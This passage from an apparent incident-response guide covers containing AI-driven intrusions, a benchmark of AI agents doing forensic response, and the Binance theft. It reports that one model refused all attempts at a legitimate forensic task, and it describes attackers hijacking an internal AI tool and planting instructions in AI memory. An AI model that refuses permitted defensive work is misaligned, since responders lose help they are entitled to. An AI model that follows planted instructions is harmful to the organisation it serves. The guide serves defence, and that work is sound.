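An attacker could also trigger alerts deliberately to make an organisation disconnect its own systems. A limit on automatic actions helps: for example, the software could isolate up to 5% of staff computers in an hour and then call a person before isolating more. Real ransomware could spread during the wait, so someone has to be available to answer within a few minutes. If nobody is, it is safer to let the software keep isolating staff computers and apply the limit only to servers.

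Someone should also be responsible for reversing each action. A person should review every isolation within an hour during the day or, at night, before the next shift. Isolation should not end automatically after a fixed time, because an intruder could wait it out. It is better to leave an isolated machine switched on, since turning it off erases the contents of its memory, which investigators may need.

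### How well AI agents do response work

AI agents could shorten the work that follows isolation, when responders find out what the intruder did and plan the repair. The most detailed public test of this is *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

The researchers attacked ten cloud servers, eight running Linux and two running Windows, and saved a copy of each disk. An agent received a read-only copy with the alerts and scan results from a security product. It had to report how the attacker got in, what they changed and how to repair the server. Only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions had triggered alerts, so the agent had to find the rest by searching the disk.

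Experts divided the task into 280 checkpoints. For each, an agent could earn up to three points for finding and explaining a problem and up to two for planning a correct and complete fix. Three AI models did the grading. On a sample of 60 checkpoints, their scores were within one point of a human expert's 98% of the time, and they were slightly stricter. Wang and colleagues tested 23 models, including these:

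| Model | Finding problems | Planning fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% |

No model found and fixed every problem on any of the servers. All were better at finding problems than at planning repairs. Their first suggestion, such as stopping a malicious program, was often right, but they then left out steps like replacing leaked credentials or checking that the server still worked.

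They also tended to follow the alerts and miss what the intruder had hidden. The models averaged 75.4% on finding malicious files, programs and connections, but only 58.8% on finding persistence mechanisms, the changes that let an intruder return after a restart or a clean-up. This is a serious weakness because one missed mechanism can undo the rest of the work. An ordinary scanner scored only 2.1% on persistence.

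Opus 4.7 ranked first, but it refused every attempt at one of the ten servers, which involved a self-spreading malicious software package, and the researchers averaged its scores over the other nine. If they had counted the refusal as zero, its scores would have been 71.1% and 59.2%, and its average would have fallen below those of Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1. In a real incident, a refusal leaves the responder without the model's help, as Hugging Face found in July.

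When researchers gave agents the general written procedures of an experienced response team, Opus 4.7's score for finding persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, and its score for planning their removal rose from 49% to 75%. But GLM-5.1 became 12 points worse at finding problems on one server, probably because it stopped looking once it reached the end of the listed procedures. Organisations that use agents should give them the response plan and tell them to look for problems it doesn't cover.

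The scores understate what agents can do now, because newer models have come out since the test. In other respects, the test was easier than a real incident. The disks did not change, no intruder reacted to the agent, and bad plans did no harm because nobody carried them out. Speed did not count towards the score. The researchers compared the agents with a scanner, not human responders, so 79% could be better or worse than a tired analyst would manage.

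Data from real incidents are scarce, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 provides no measure of accuracy or time saved. Hutchins expects defending agents to lag behind attacking ones because their task is harder. An attacking agent usually learns at once whether a step worked, while a defending agent has to sort through many more signals, keep services running and confirm that containment succeeded. This argument seems right for investigation and repair, but it is a weaker objection to using an agent for the first few minutes, when it only has to choose from a short list of approved actions.

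### Decisions to leave to a person

An agent can safely collect evidence, draft a timeline, suggest which machines to check next and carry out reversible actions that management has approved. It should be allowed to isolate a machine or lock an account, but not to undo either action. A hijacked agent that can only add restrictions will cause disruption, but one that can also lift them could let the intruder back in. The limits on automatic isolation should apply to agents too.

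A person should decide on any action that is hard to reverse or could endanger someone, such as stopping a production line, disconnecting a hospital's clinical systems, shutting down the central account system or deleting data. To avoid delays, the plan can name two people for each of these decisions, give them 15 minutes to respond and state what the analyst on duty may do if neither answers. For a hospital's clinical systems, the default might be to leave them running and disconnect the systems around them.

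A person should also decide whether an intruder has gone. On SecRespond, agents were weakest at finding an intruder's hidden ways back in and checking that a repair succeeded, and this decision depends on both. When an agent reports that a server is clean, a responder should check the server and keep it isolated until the check is complete.

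## Removing the attacker, recovering and reporting

Containment stops an intruder from spreading, but the intruder may still have working passwords, hidden programs and access to machines that nobody has checked. Responders then have to find everything the intruder reached (scoping), remove all of the intruder's access (eviction) and restore the damaged systems. They also have to report the incident, often before they have finished any of this.

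### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance's own account at length, and *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds details of the response.

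| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, who works on Binance's wallets, clicks a malicious advert and installs a tampered copy of a common Mac tool. Binance notices, replaces the computer and changes the related credentials |
| September | Engineer B downloads an "assignment" from a fake job interview onto a work computer. The security software misses the malware in it |
| 20 October | From B's computer, the attacker uses one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into the computers of A and a third engineer, C |
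| 29 October, 17:15–19:56 | On C's computer, the attacker uses credentials stolen from A to install a program and run a malicious script |
| 29 October, 20:05 UTC | The first transfers begin, and 233 million units of the currency XRP leave within four minutes |
| 29 October, 23:56 UTC | The last unauthorised transfer |

Binance's cleanup in June appears to have been thorough. The attacker found the token (a digital pass that works without a password) used in October on A's computer after the second break-in. But the attacker had already learned who worked on the wallets, and changing passwords could not undo that. After removing an attacker, an organisation should expect another attempt on the same people and watch their accounts closely for several months.

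The attacker used A's token on C's computer. A token tied to A's computer would have failed there, but the attacker also controlled A's computer and might have used the token there instead. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the wallet system would have been a stronger barrier.

Binance suspended withdrawals once it noticed the large transfers, but this did not stop all of them. The attacker had used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account, and Binance had to work out how to revoke the authorisations while the theft continued. Other organisations also have permissions that stay active during a general shutdown, such as scheduled payments and suppliers' standing connections. A response plan should include tested instructions for cancelling each one.

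Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the hijacked AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he calls the other steps classic methods and says "none of it required a model". He is probably right about how the attacker got in, since fake recruiters and tampered software are old tricks. It is less clear that he is right about the rest of the attack, because Binance describes the malware as previously unknown and the method of authorising transfers as advanced. Segal also sells a product for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, though his point about AI tools does little to promote it.

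It is unclear how the tool let the attacker into the other two computers. It may have held credentials for them, had permission to run commands on them, or passed malicious instructions to their owners' assistants. Each would need a different fix. Bulusu (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, that Binance has commissioned outside reviews from Mandiant and two other firms, and more may emerge from these. Nothing public yet shows that a model ran the attack, so for now it is not an example of an AI-driven attack.

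### Finding everything the attacker reached

Responders often begin scoping with lists of known malicious files, each identified by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing one character of a file produces a completely different hash, so a list from another victim is of little use if a model has written new tools for each target. Hashes still help within a single organisation, where the attacker may have copied the same file to several machines.

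Attackers can change their files more easily than their behaviour. They still have to log in to other machines to spread and read data to steal it. Responders should search their records for accounts logging in to machines they have never used, programs reading stored passwords, new administrator accounts, and large transfers to unfamiliar addresses. Unusually fast activity is another possible sign.

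The search works outwards from what the team already knows:

1. List every account that someone used on the first compromised machine since the break-in, and every credential stored there.
2. Find every machine where those accounts and credentials have logged in since then.
3. Repeat both steps for each of those machines that shows signs of the intruder, until no new ones appear.
4. Search separately for other ways in, such as servers with the same flaw or employees who received the same message.

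The fourth step matters more with an AI-driven attacker, who can open several unconnected footholds at once. Suppose responders have a 95% chance of finding any given foothold. If there are 20, the chance of finding them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20, responders would need a 99.7% chance of finding each one.

Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many compromised machines have not been found. If one team finds 12 from login records, another finds 10 by looking for unusual programs, and 8 appear on both lists, they have found 14 in total. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the compromised machines, there are about 15, so one probably remains to be found. If only 4 appeared on both lists, the teams would have found 18 of an estimated 30, leaving 12. Well-hidden compromises tend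 to escape both searches, so the real number is likely to be higher than the estimate.

Employees can also shorten the search for the attacker's first foothold by admitting to a mistake. Segal points out that someone who ran a fake recruiter's program on a work laptop has to reveal a job hunt to report it. He recommends that organisations promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. This takes almost no money or effort, and a same-day report could save responders weeks of searching.

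### Shutting the attacker out

Suppose an intruder takes over a laptop and copies a token that gives access to the company's cloud storage. The IT team wipes the laptop, which removes the malware, then reinstalls everything and closes the case without revoking the token. The intruder uses the token to connect to the storage from another computer, finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to return to the network.

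Responders should assume that the intruder has copied every credential on a compromised machine. Changing a password may leave existing sessions open, and it usually has no effect on keys and tokens.

| What the intruder may hold | What to do |
|---|---|
| Passwords | Change them from a clean computer, since malware on the old one could capture the new password |
| Live sessions | End them all and make users log in again |
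| Keys and tokens used by programs | Revoke the old ones, issue new ones and update the programs that depend on them |
| Certificates | Revoke them and check that other systems reject them |
| Additions to accounts | Remove unfamiliar login devices, email-forwarding rules and connected apps |
| Control of a Windows network's account system | Rebuild the affected servers and reset the account that signs login tickets twice, because Windows also remembers its previous password |

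Responders have traditionally watched an intruder quietly until they knew the full scope of the intrusion, then cleaned up everything at once, because they feared that an intruder who noticed a partial clean-up would establish access elsewhere. An AI agent makes both a partial clean-up and waiting riskier, because it can react to a locked account within seconds and do more damage in a day of observation.

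A reasonable compromise is to immediately isolate the machines and lock the accounts known to be affected, then remove the attacker's remaining access in one planned operation of a few hours. Before that operation, the team should close the original way in and prepare new credentials. It should discuss the plan by phone or on a separate messaging service, since the intruder may be able to read the company's email.

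Revoked credentials can still serve as an alarm. If someone tries a revoked token a week later, responders know the attacker is still trying to get in and can see where the attempt came from.

### Restoring systems

An intruder with administrator rights can destroy ordinary backups, so organisations should keep at least one copy out of reach of their ordinary administrator accounts, either offline or in storage that nobody can change for a set period. An AI agent that has mapped the network will probably find any backup server connected to it.

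The backups also need to go back to before the break-in. In the Binance case, the theft came between four and eight weeks after Engineer B's computer was infected. If an organisation in a similar case kept only 30 days of backups, nearly every copy could date from after the attacker arrived. It is usually safer to rebuild the operating system and programs from the makers' original software and restore only the data. Documents and databases can contain malicious code too, but there are fewer places to hide it in them.

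Restoring a server from an old backup also brings back any flaws patched since the backup was made, and an old account database may contain passwords that the team has just replaced. Attackers who use AI can scan for vulnerable machines continually, so a restored server may face a new attack soon after it reconnects. The team should patch the server and change its credentials before reconnecting it.

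The usual order of restoration follows what each system depends on:

1. The account system, since everything else uses it to decide who may log in.
2. Basic network services, logging and security tools, so that the team can see whether the intruder returns.
3. The systems that keep people safe or that the organisation can't operate without.
4. Everything else, in an order that management has agreed beforehand.

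Copying the data can take longer than planners expect. Restoring 20 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 44 hours at full speed and nearly four days at half speed. Planners can calculate this for each important system before an incident and compare the result with how long the organisation could manage without that system.

Before reconnecting a system, someone other than the person who rebuilt it should check that:

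- the original way in is closed;
- all its credentials are new;
- no unexplained accounts, scheduled tasks or outgoing connections remain;
- its logs reach the monitoring team;
- the functions the business needs work correctly.

The team should reconnect systems in small groups and watch each group for about a day before adding the next. Managers will want to skip this because it is slow, but reconnecting everything at once could let an intruder who survived on one system reach all the others again.

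### The organisation's own AI tools

AI tools need separate coverage in the plan because an attacker can use their access, as at Binance, and because their records can show what the attacker did. One detailed guide is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which follows NIST's six functions and adds AI-specific guidance to each. CoSAI is a project of the standards body OASIS Open, which announced the framework in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

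The first addition is an inventory of the organisation's AI models that records the owner, data and importance of each. For incident response, each entry should also list the accounts the tool uses, the systems it can change and the steps for revoking its access. Responders need those steps because the tool's key to the company's code can still work after someone closes the chat window.

The second is a record of what each tool did. Of the dozen things CoSAI lists to log, the most useful for investigating an intrusion are the time, the user's identity, the prompt, the response, the documents the tool retrieved, the actions it took and a session number that links them. With these, an investigator could distinguish an engineer's request from an attacker's, or find the email that contained hidden instructions. Repeating the session isn't a reliable substitute for this record, because a model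 may respond differently to the same prompt.

These records can disappear quickly. In *Preparing for AI incidents* (2026), Brian Hengesbaugh, a Baker McKenzie lawyer who advises on data and cyber incidents, advises organisations to plan how they would save prompts, outputs, agent memory and the history of actions. The logs may contain passwords and personal data that staff typed into the tool, so the organisation should limit who can read them.

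CoSAI recommends copying evidence before containing an incident. That is sensible when a chatbot is giving strange answers, but too slow when an attacker is using an AI tool to reach other computers. In that case, responders should first revoke the tool's access without erasing its memory, then copy the memory before anyone resets it.

Evicting the attacker also means clearing any instructions they left in the tool's long-term memory or in a document it regularly consults, because the tool could follow them again after it gets a new key. CoSAI's framework includes steps for resetting memory, quarantining doubtful sources and returning to an earlier version of the model or its settings. It also warns that AI tools used for investigation can become targets, so responders should run them in an isolated environment.

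In the framework's sample table of roles, an AI engineer is responsible for taking a model offline, the incident commander is accountable, and the lawyers are consulted. Switching off a tool should be pre-authorised, so it is better to consult the lawyers in advance.

The framework's main limitation is that it deals with attacks on AI systems and mentions attacks by AI only briefly. It also covers problems such as biased outputs, which have little to do with intrusions. It therefore can't replace an ordinary incident response plan, and it refers readers to NIST for general guidance. Hengesbaugh recommends adding an AI procedure to the existing plan rather than writing a separate one. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, also treats AI incident response as an extension of existing arrangements. This seems right, because responders may not know in the first hour whether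 an incident involves an AI tool.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank possible improvements to AI security, and response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects opinion, and nobody seems to have measured whether organisations with such playbooks recover faster.

### Legal deadlines in the EU and the US

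The EU's NIS2 directive covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. In the US, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule covers listed companies, and a 2022 law known as CIRCIA will cover critical infrastructure.

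| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | A fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report one month after that notification |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours after becoming aware of an actively exploited flaw in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | A fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or one month after the fuller notification for an incident |
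| SEC rule | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material | An amendment when missing facts become available |
| CIRCIA (once its final rule takes effect) | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred, and 24 hours after paying a ransom | Updates when substantial new facts emerge |

CIRCIA's deadlines do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 date Congress set for the rule and moved its target to May 2026. US infrastructure operators should check the rule's current status before putting CIRCIA's deadlines in a plan. CoSAI mentions CIRCIA's "strict timelines" alongside laws already in force, which could suggest that they already apply.

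The reporting periods start at different moments. Under NIS2, the 24 hours begin when the organisation becomes aware of a significant incident. The SEC's four days begin only when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC requires the company to make that decision without unreasonable delay.

Other laws may apply to the same incident. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, normally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator of a personal data breach. EU financial firms have separate, tighter deadlines under DORA. Every US state has its own breach-notification law. EU countries implement NIS2 through national laws, so the reporting form and the authority that receives it vary by country. A lawyer should list these requirements on one page for the organisation before an incident.

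The Cyber Resilience Act does not require organisations to report attacks that exploit a product made by someone else. But telling the manufacturer about a zero-day can start its 24-hour deadline for reporting the flaw, which can get a warning to other users sooner.

### Reporting incomplete facts and overlapping incidents

The first NIS2 report is only an early warning, in which the organisation has to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact. The SEC also lets a company file before it has all the facts, as long as it says that some are missing and adds them later.

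An early report should separate what the team has confirmed from what it suspects, and give a time for the next update. "We have found no evidence so far that data left the network" is safer than "no data was stolen", especially if the logs are incomplete. A report should call an attack AI-driven only if there is specific evidence, such as prompts left on a server, since ordinary scripts can also work very fast.

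Some claims of data theft are false. In *Companies face cyber pain as hackers press AI advantage*, Hengesbaugh describes extortionists who name a company on a leak site and then offer "proof" that belongs to someone else or appears to be AI-generated. He advises checking the facts before sending privacy notices. One quick check is to compare the format of a few leaked records with that of the real database. But once a company has confirmed a serious intrusion, it can't delay its NIS2 early warning while it checks what the intruder took.

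Hengesbaugh also warns against telling customers about an incident before knowing whether it affects their data, because the message could trigger their own legal deadlines and take up their responders' time. This is a fair point about formal notices, but customers whom an attacker may be able to reach through a shared connection need a short technical warning at once so that they can disconnect it.

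A breach that halts production for a week costs a company just as much when its competitors have had one too. His suggestion that an incident might no longer count as material because attacks have become so common therefore needs qualifying, although investors may pay less attention to a routine breach than they used to.

When incidents overlap, each needs its own record of when the organisation became aware of it and when its reports are due. Suppose a company covered by NIS2 becomes aware of one significant incident at 2 a.m. on Monday and another at 2 a.m. on Wednesday. The full notification for the first and the early warning for the second are both due at 2 a.m. on Thursday. If the company is also listed in the US and decides on Wednesday that the first incident is material, its SEC filing is due the following Tuesday. Someone outside the technical team should manage these deadlines,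 because the investigators will be busy.

If the incidents turn out to have the same cause, the organisation should tell the regulator and ask whether to combine the reports, keeping to the original deadlines until it gets an answer. The SEC counts a series of related intrusions as one incident, so several that seem minor separately may be material together. EU rules for cloud providers and some other digital firms similarly combine incidents that share an apparent root cause and happen within six months of each other, if their total cost is high enough.

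### Contacting the AI company

The AI company may contact a victim first, as Anthropic did with organisations affected by the 2025 espionage campaign. An organisation should therefore publish a security contact address and have someone check it every day. Staff should confirm any warning through the AI company's official website, because an attacker could easily fake one.

Responders should contact an AI company when they find a sign that the attacker used its model, such as an access key in the attacker's script, a saved prompt or connections from a compromised machine to the model's service. They should do this the same day if they can, because AI companies may delete records after a few weeks. The message should include exact times with the time zone, network addresses and any account identifiers. An access key is especially useful because the company can use it to find the account directly.

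What the company can supply depends on whose account the attacker used:

| How the attacker used the model | Whom to contact | What they may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Through the victim's own account or a stolen key | The AI company, as its customer | Cancellation of the key, usage records, and any prompts and outputs it has kept |
| Through the attacker's own account | The AI company and the police | A ban on the account, a warning about other targets, and records for the police |
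| Through a reseller | The AI company and the police | The same, but it may be hard to separate the attacker from the reseller's other users |
| On a rented server with an open-weight model | The hosting company and the police | Payment details or a copy of the server, but the model's developer will have no records |

AI companies usually won't give a victim the contents of someone else's account, for privacy reasons. In the US, police and other government bodies can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they obtain a court order, and can renew the request. Victims should ask the police early to make such a request. An organisation can also cover AI incidents in its own contracts with AI companies, as Hengesbaugh recommends. The contracts should specify how long the company keeps logs, how to reach it at night and how quickly it will cancel a key.

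The AI company's records can show which systems the attacker asked about and what the model reported back, which could reveal footholds that the victim has missed. But the model's reports can be wrong. Some of the credentials Claude reported to the attackers in the 2025 campaign did not work. Responders should check each claim, such as a report that the model copied a database, against their own logs before they widen the search or notify anyone.

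There is less guidance on how victims can tell other organisations what they learned. CISA has published a playbook for AI developers, providers and users to work together on AI security incidents, and the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance. File hashes lose much of their value against tools written for one victim, so a useful warning would describe how the attacker got in, which kinds of account it used and what its activity looked like in the logs.

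## Rehearsing the plan and measuring readiness

A response plan assumes that an analyst will isolate a laptop at night, that a retained firm will send investigators and that the backups will restore. An organisation can test each of these assumptions before an attack. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* describes a 2026 survey of 600 senior security decision-makers by the response firm Sygnia. The survey found that 99% of their organisations had a formal plan, but 73% of the respondents would not be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day.

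The headline of Sygnia's *73% of CISOs Unprepared for the Next Big Cyber Attack* is stronger than those answers justify, and Sygnia sells help with preparing for attacks. The finding that 90% of respondents expected coordination to break down during an incident is more useful, because coordination is easy to test.

### What ISACA's survey asked

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, published its 2026 State of Cybersecurity survey on 22 September. It surveyed more than 1,800 security professionals, 494 of them in Europe. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) shows that 64% of organisations worldwide and 71% in Europe had not run any AI incident-response exercises. If everyone answered the question, the share outside Europe was about 61%. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the 71% figure without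 limiting it to Europe.

The question was about "AI-related incident exercises", which covers both attacks that use AI and failures of the organisation's own AI. Hinton lists three common scenarios: sensitive data leaking through AI systems (24% of AI-related exercises), AI-enabled phishing and fraud (23%), and misuse of generative AI by staff (21%). None involves an AI agent breaking into a network. An organisation could therefore have run an AI exercise without rehearsing an AI-driven attack. Another might have rehearsed a very fast ransomware attack but answered that it had run no AI-related exercises.

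Worldwide, only 8% of the survey's respondents reported regular AI exercises, while 17% reported that broader cyber exercises included AI incidents. This is good evidence that AI exercises are rare, but the survey does not measure how many organisations are unprepared for AI-driven attacks. Respondents also answered as individuals, and some may not know what other departments have rehearsed. For most organisations, including AI incidents in broader exercises is probably better than running separate ones, just as an AI procedure works better inside the existing response plan.

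ISACA (2026) separately polled more than 3,400 people about their organisations' own AI. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested way to shut an AI system down, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one during a security incident. An organisation can measure that time in an afternoon by switching a system off.

### Three ways to test a plan

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, people talk through an invented incident. In a live drill, they carry out part of the response on real equipment. An organisation can also hire testers, who now often use AI agents, to attack its systems and see whether its team stops them. The costs below are rough estimates.

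| | Discussion exercise | Live drill | Hired attackers using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals | Unclear authority, missing contacts, conflicting priorities | Whether isolation, restoration and new credentials work, and how long they take | Whether alerts fire and the team acts before the attacker moves on |
| Misses | Technical failures, and most delays | Disagreements among managers, and attacks nobody noticed | Legal, insurance and supplier problems, and any system outside the agreed scope |
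| Cost | About 46 hours of staff time (ten people for three hours, plus two days' preparation) | Two or three people for half a day, plus some disruption | About $40,000 for two testers at $2,000 a day each for ten days |

The model costs little, as AISI's runs showed, so nearly all of the $40,000 pays for people to plan the test, supervise the agents and explain the results.

Discussion exercises do not need access to security systems, as Lund (2022) points out in *Optimize Incident Response Plans with Smarter Security Tabletop Exercises*, so they are abstract. Someone says "we isolate the laptop", and everyone moves on as if that took no time. Most of the exercises that researchers have studied are also linear, meaning that the next event is the same whatever the players decide, so the players never see the consequences of a slow decision.

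It makes sense to start with a discussion, because an organisation doesn't need to pay for a simulated attack to find out that nobody is authorised to disconnect a server. Live drills can then test whether people can do what they said they could. Google Cloud recommends practising evidence collection on workstations, servers and cloud systems at least every six months. The team should decide beforehand where to store copies of a machine's memory.

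### A Friday-evening exercise

This exercise combines a discussion with a few live steps. The company is a food wholesaler in the EU with 400 employees, an outside monitoring service and a retainer with a response firm. Its head of IT is on a flight until midnight. At 18:40 an intruder takes over an accounts clerk's laptop, but the players learn of it only from the first alert.

| Time | Event | Decision | Who must take it | Failed if not done by |
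|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | Someone is copying stored passwords from the laptop | Isolate the laptop and lock the clerk's account | The monitoring service's analyst, without asking anyone | 18:53 |
| 19:10 | The intruder is using an administrator's token on two servers, one of which runs warehouse orders | Isolate both servers, end all administrators' sessions, revoke their tokens and lock every administrator account except the emergency one | The operations director, or the incident manager if the director has not answered by 19:20 | 19:25 |
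| 19:45 | The company's AI assistant is reading payroll files for an employee who is on holiday | Switch off the assistant and revoke its access | The analyst | 19:55 |
| 19:45 | The same event | Decide which incident comes first | The incident manager | 20:05 |
| 20:15 | The retained firm cannot send anyone until Monday | Call a second firm, notify the insurer and ask to use any qualified firm | The incident manager, with the finance director approving the cost | 20:45 |
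| 21:00 | The supplier of the remote-access gateway releases an emergency patch for a flaw that attackers are already using | Disconnect or shield the gateway, save its logs and a copy of its disk, then patch it | The deputy head of IT | 01:00 to disconnect or shield, 21:00 on Saturday to patch |

The time limits are a judgement based on the containment and patching limits recommended earlier. The intruder spreads 30 minutes after arriving, close to the average breakout time for criminals.

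The 19:10 decision is hard because isolating the order server stops Saturday's deliveries of fresh food. The operations director may want proof of damage, but by the time there is proof, the intruder may have reached every server. The plan should therefore make isolation the default. If the players missed the 18:53 limit, the facilitator tells them that the intruder has reached five servers and the backup system, so that their delay has a consequence.

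At 19:45, players should deal with the intruder on the servers first, because the analyst can cut off the assistant in minutes and review its records later. They will probably argue about whether the two incidents are connected, but they don't need to settle that on Friday night as long as they record each one separately. A lawyer should note the time when the team judges an incident significant. If that is 19:25, the NIS2 early warning is due by 19:25 on Saturday.

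The retained firm turns the players down only if one of them has called it. If nobody has called by 20:15, the facilitator says nothing, and the players lose time until one of them notices that the call hasn't been made. If the second firm is also full, the incident manager has to decide what to do without specialists. A sensible response is to keep the affected machines isolated but switched on, watch for new alerts and postpone the detailed investigation.

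The team is working from home through the gateway that needs patching. Disconnecting it would shut out the responders as well as any attacker, so somebody has to travel to the office first. Patching before saving the evidence counts as a failure, even if the patch is on time, because the intruder may have got in through the gateway.

The first hour should run in real time. Players should phone the real numbers and use the real console to isolate a spare laptop. Every call should begin with the words "this is an exercise". After 20:15 the facilitator can skip ahead, which keeps the exercise to about three hours. One person plays the outsiders, and another writes down when each decision was made. Everyone should know a phrase that stops the exercise if a real incident begins. At least one run should take place on a Friday evening, because a Tuesday-morning run won't show who answers the phone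 at that time.

The organisers should also write down what they could not find out while preparing, such as the insurer's night-time phone number. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), on a US national exercise, draws its findings from the design stage as well as the exercise and the feedback afterwards. For each missed limit, one person should fix the cause by a set date, and the team should then repeat that step.

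### Four measures and how they mislead

**Time to contain** should cover the same period as the containment limit, starting at the first alert. A team can improve its figure without getting faster by starting the clock when an analyst opens the alert, or stopping it when someone replies. Percentage targets can also hide the worst cases. According to Trethowans' *Lessons from the ICO’s Capita enforcement action*, the outsourcing company Capita aimed to respond to 95% of alerts of a certain priority within an hour. If a team had a similar target for containment, it could contain 95 of 100 intrusions in 30 minutes, take 58 hours over each of the other five, and still meet the target with a median of 30 minutes. The slowest case and the figures for nights and weekends are therefore worth reporting separately.

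**The share of systems that can be isolated at once** depends on which systems the organisation counts. If 950 of the 1,000 machines on its list have the necessary software, the share is 95%. If another 100 machines are unlisted and lack the software, it is 86%. The unlisted machines may be the most exposed. ExecutiveGov reports that some public-facing systems at a breached US agency had no endpoint protection. The organisation should also test isolation on a random sample, because installed software does not always work. Even if all 20 machines in a sample disconnect, the true share could be as low as about 83%.

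**Time to restore from backup** can look misleadingly short when the test restores one small server while everything else is working. A realistic test begins without the account system and ends when an employee can complete an ordinary task, such as taking an order. Research by the security firms Arete and Cyentia found that ransomware victims with backups were no less likely to pay than those without. But victims who were able to recover paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for those who were not. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), which summarises the research, calls the second result somewhat tautological, but the result is still a good reason to measure recovery rather than count backups.

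**Time to replace all privileged credentials** is the easiest of the four to understate. An organisation may change 30 administrators' passwords in an hour but leave 200 keys used by programs untouched, or issue new keys without cancelling the old ones. Timing should end only when the old credentials no longer work, which someone has to check by trying them. Few organisations can replace every credential for practice, but they can do one system a month. Adding up the monthly times will probably give too low a total, because in a real incident several teams will need the same few experts at once.

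### Common failures and their early signs

In 2023 a Capita employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file, and a high-priority alert followed within ten minutes. *Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, states that Capita took 58 hours to respond appropriately. The target was one hour. The attacker deployed further malicious software more than four hours after the first file was downloaded, so meeting the target could have stopped the attack before then.

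The monitoring team had fallen well below its own targets for at least six months, which was the early sign. Inside Privacy's *ICO fines Capita 14 million over 2023 data breach* adds that Capita is understood to have had one analyst on each shift. A team that keeps missing its target needs more people or fewer alerts, and management should treat the misses as a warning rather than relax the target.

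Capita had also been warned at least three times about a weakness in its administrator accounts. Slaughter and May's *Preventing core technical failures* explains that testers' findings stayed within separate parts of the business and that nobody had tested the systems the attacker compromised. The same finding in two successive reports is a warning sign. One senior person should receive every test report and know which important systems have not been tested.

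Some organisations use their response plan for the first time in a real incident. After a breach at a US federal agency, CISA found that the agency had never tested its plan and did not continuously review its alerts. CISA (2025) recommends that plans include procedures for bringing in outside responders and their tools without delay. A planner can check these procedures by asking how long an outside investigator would wait for a login account.

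When some of CISA's own credentials leaked in 2026, its response was delayed because its channel for receiving reports was not set up for problems at CISA itself, according to ASIS International. HSToday's *Lessons from CISA’s Recent Cyber Incident* describes how CISA later replaced all its secrets and added logging. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian, who had raised the alarm, advises other organisations to simplify their reporting channels and test how they replace keys. An organisation can test its own channel by having an outsider send a harmless report and timing the reply.

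### Whether rehearsal reduces losses

The most direct figure comes from insurance data in Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), which reports that organisations that regularly run discussion exercises and breach drills were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Response planning ranked fifth among the 12 types of control Marsh tracks. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), Marsh matched questionnaire answers with insurance claims, as in its 2023 study.

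This is a correlation, and a slightly odd one. Exercises prepare people for what happens after a break-in, so one would expect them to make incidents cheaper rather than rarer. Marsh suggests that exercises prompt organisations to improve their other controls, which is plausible, but careful organisations are also more likely to hold exercises. In the Arete and Cyentia research, for example, victims with multi-factor authentication were less likely to pay a ransom (69% compared with 81%). A second login factor does nothing to restore encrypted files, so having one was probably a sign of a better-run organisation.

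IBM's annual study of breach costs found in 2023 that having and testing a response plan had the third-largest association with lower costs among 26 factors. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) examined 30 factors, but response planning was not one of them. The closest was offensive security testing, which includes simulated attacks by hired testers and was associated with costs about $184,000 below average.

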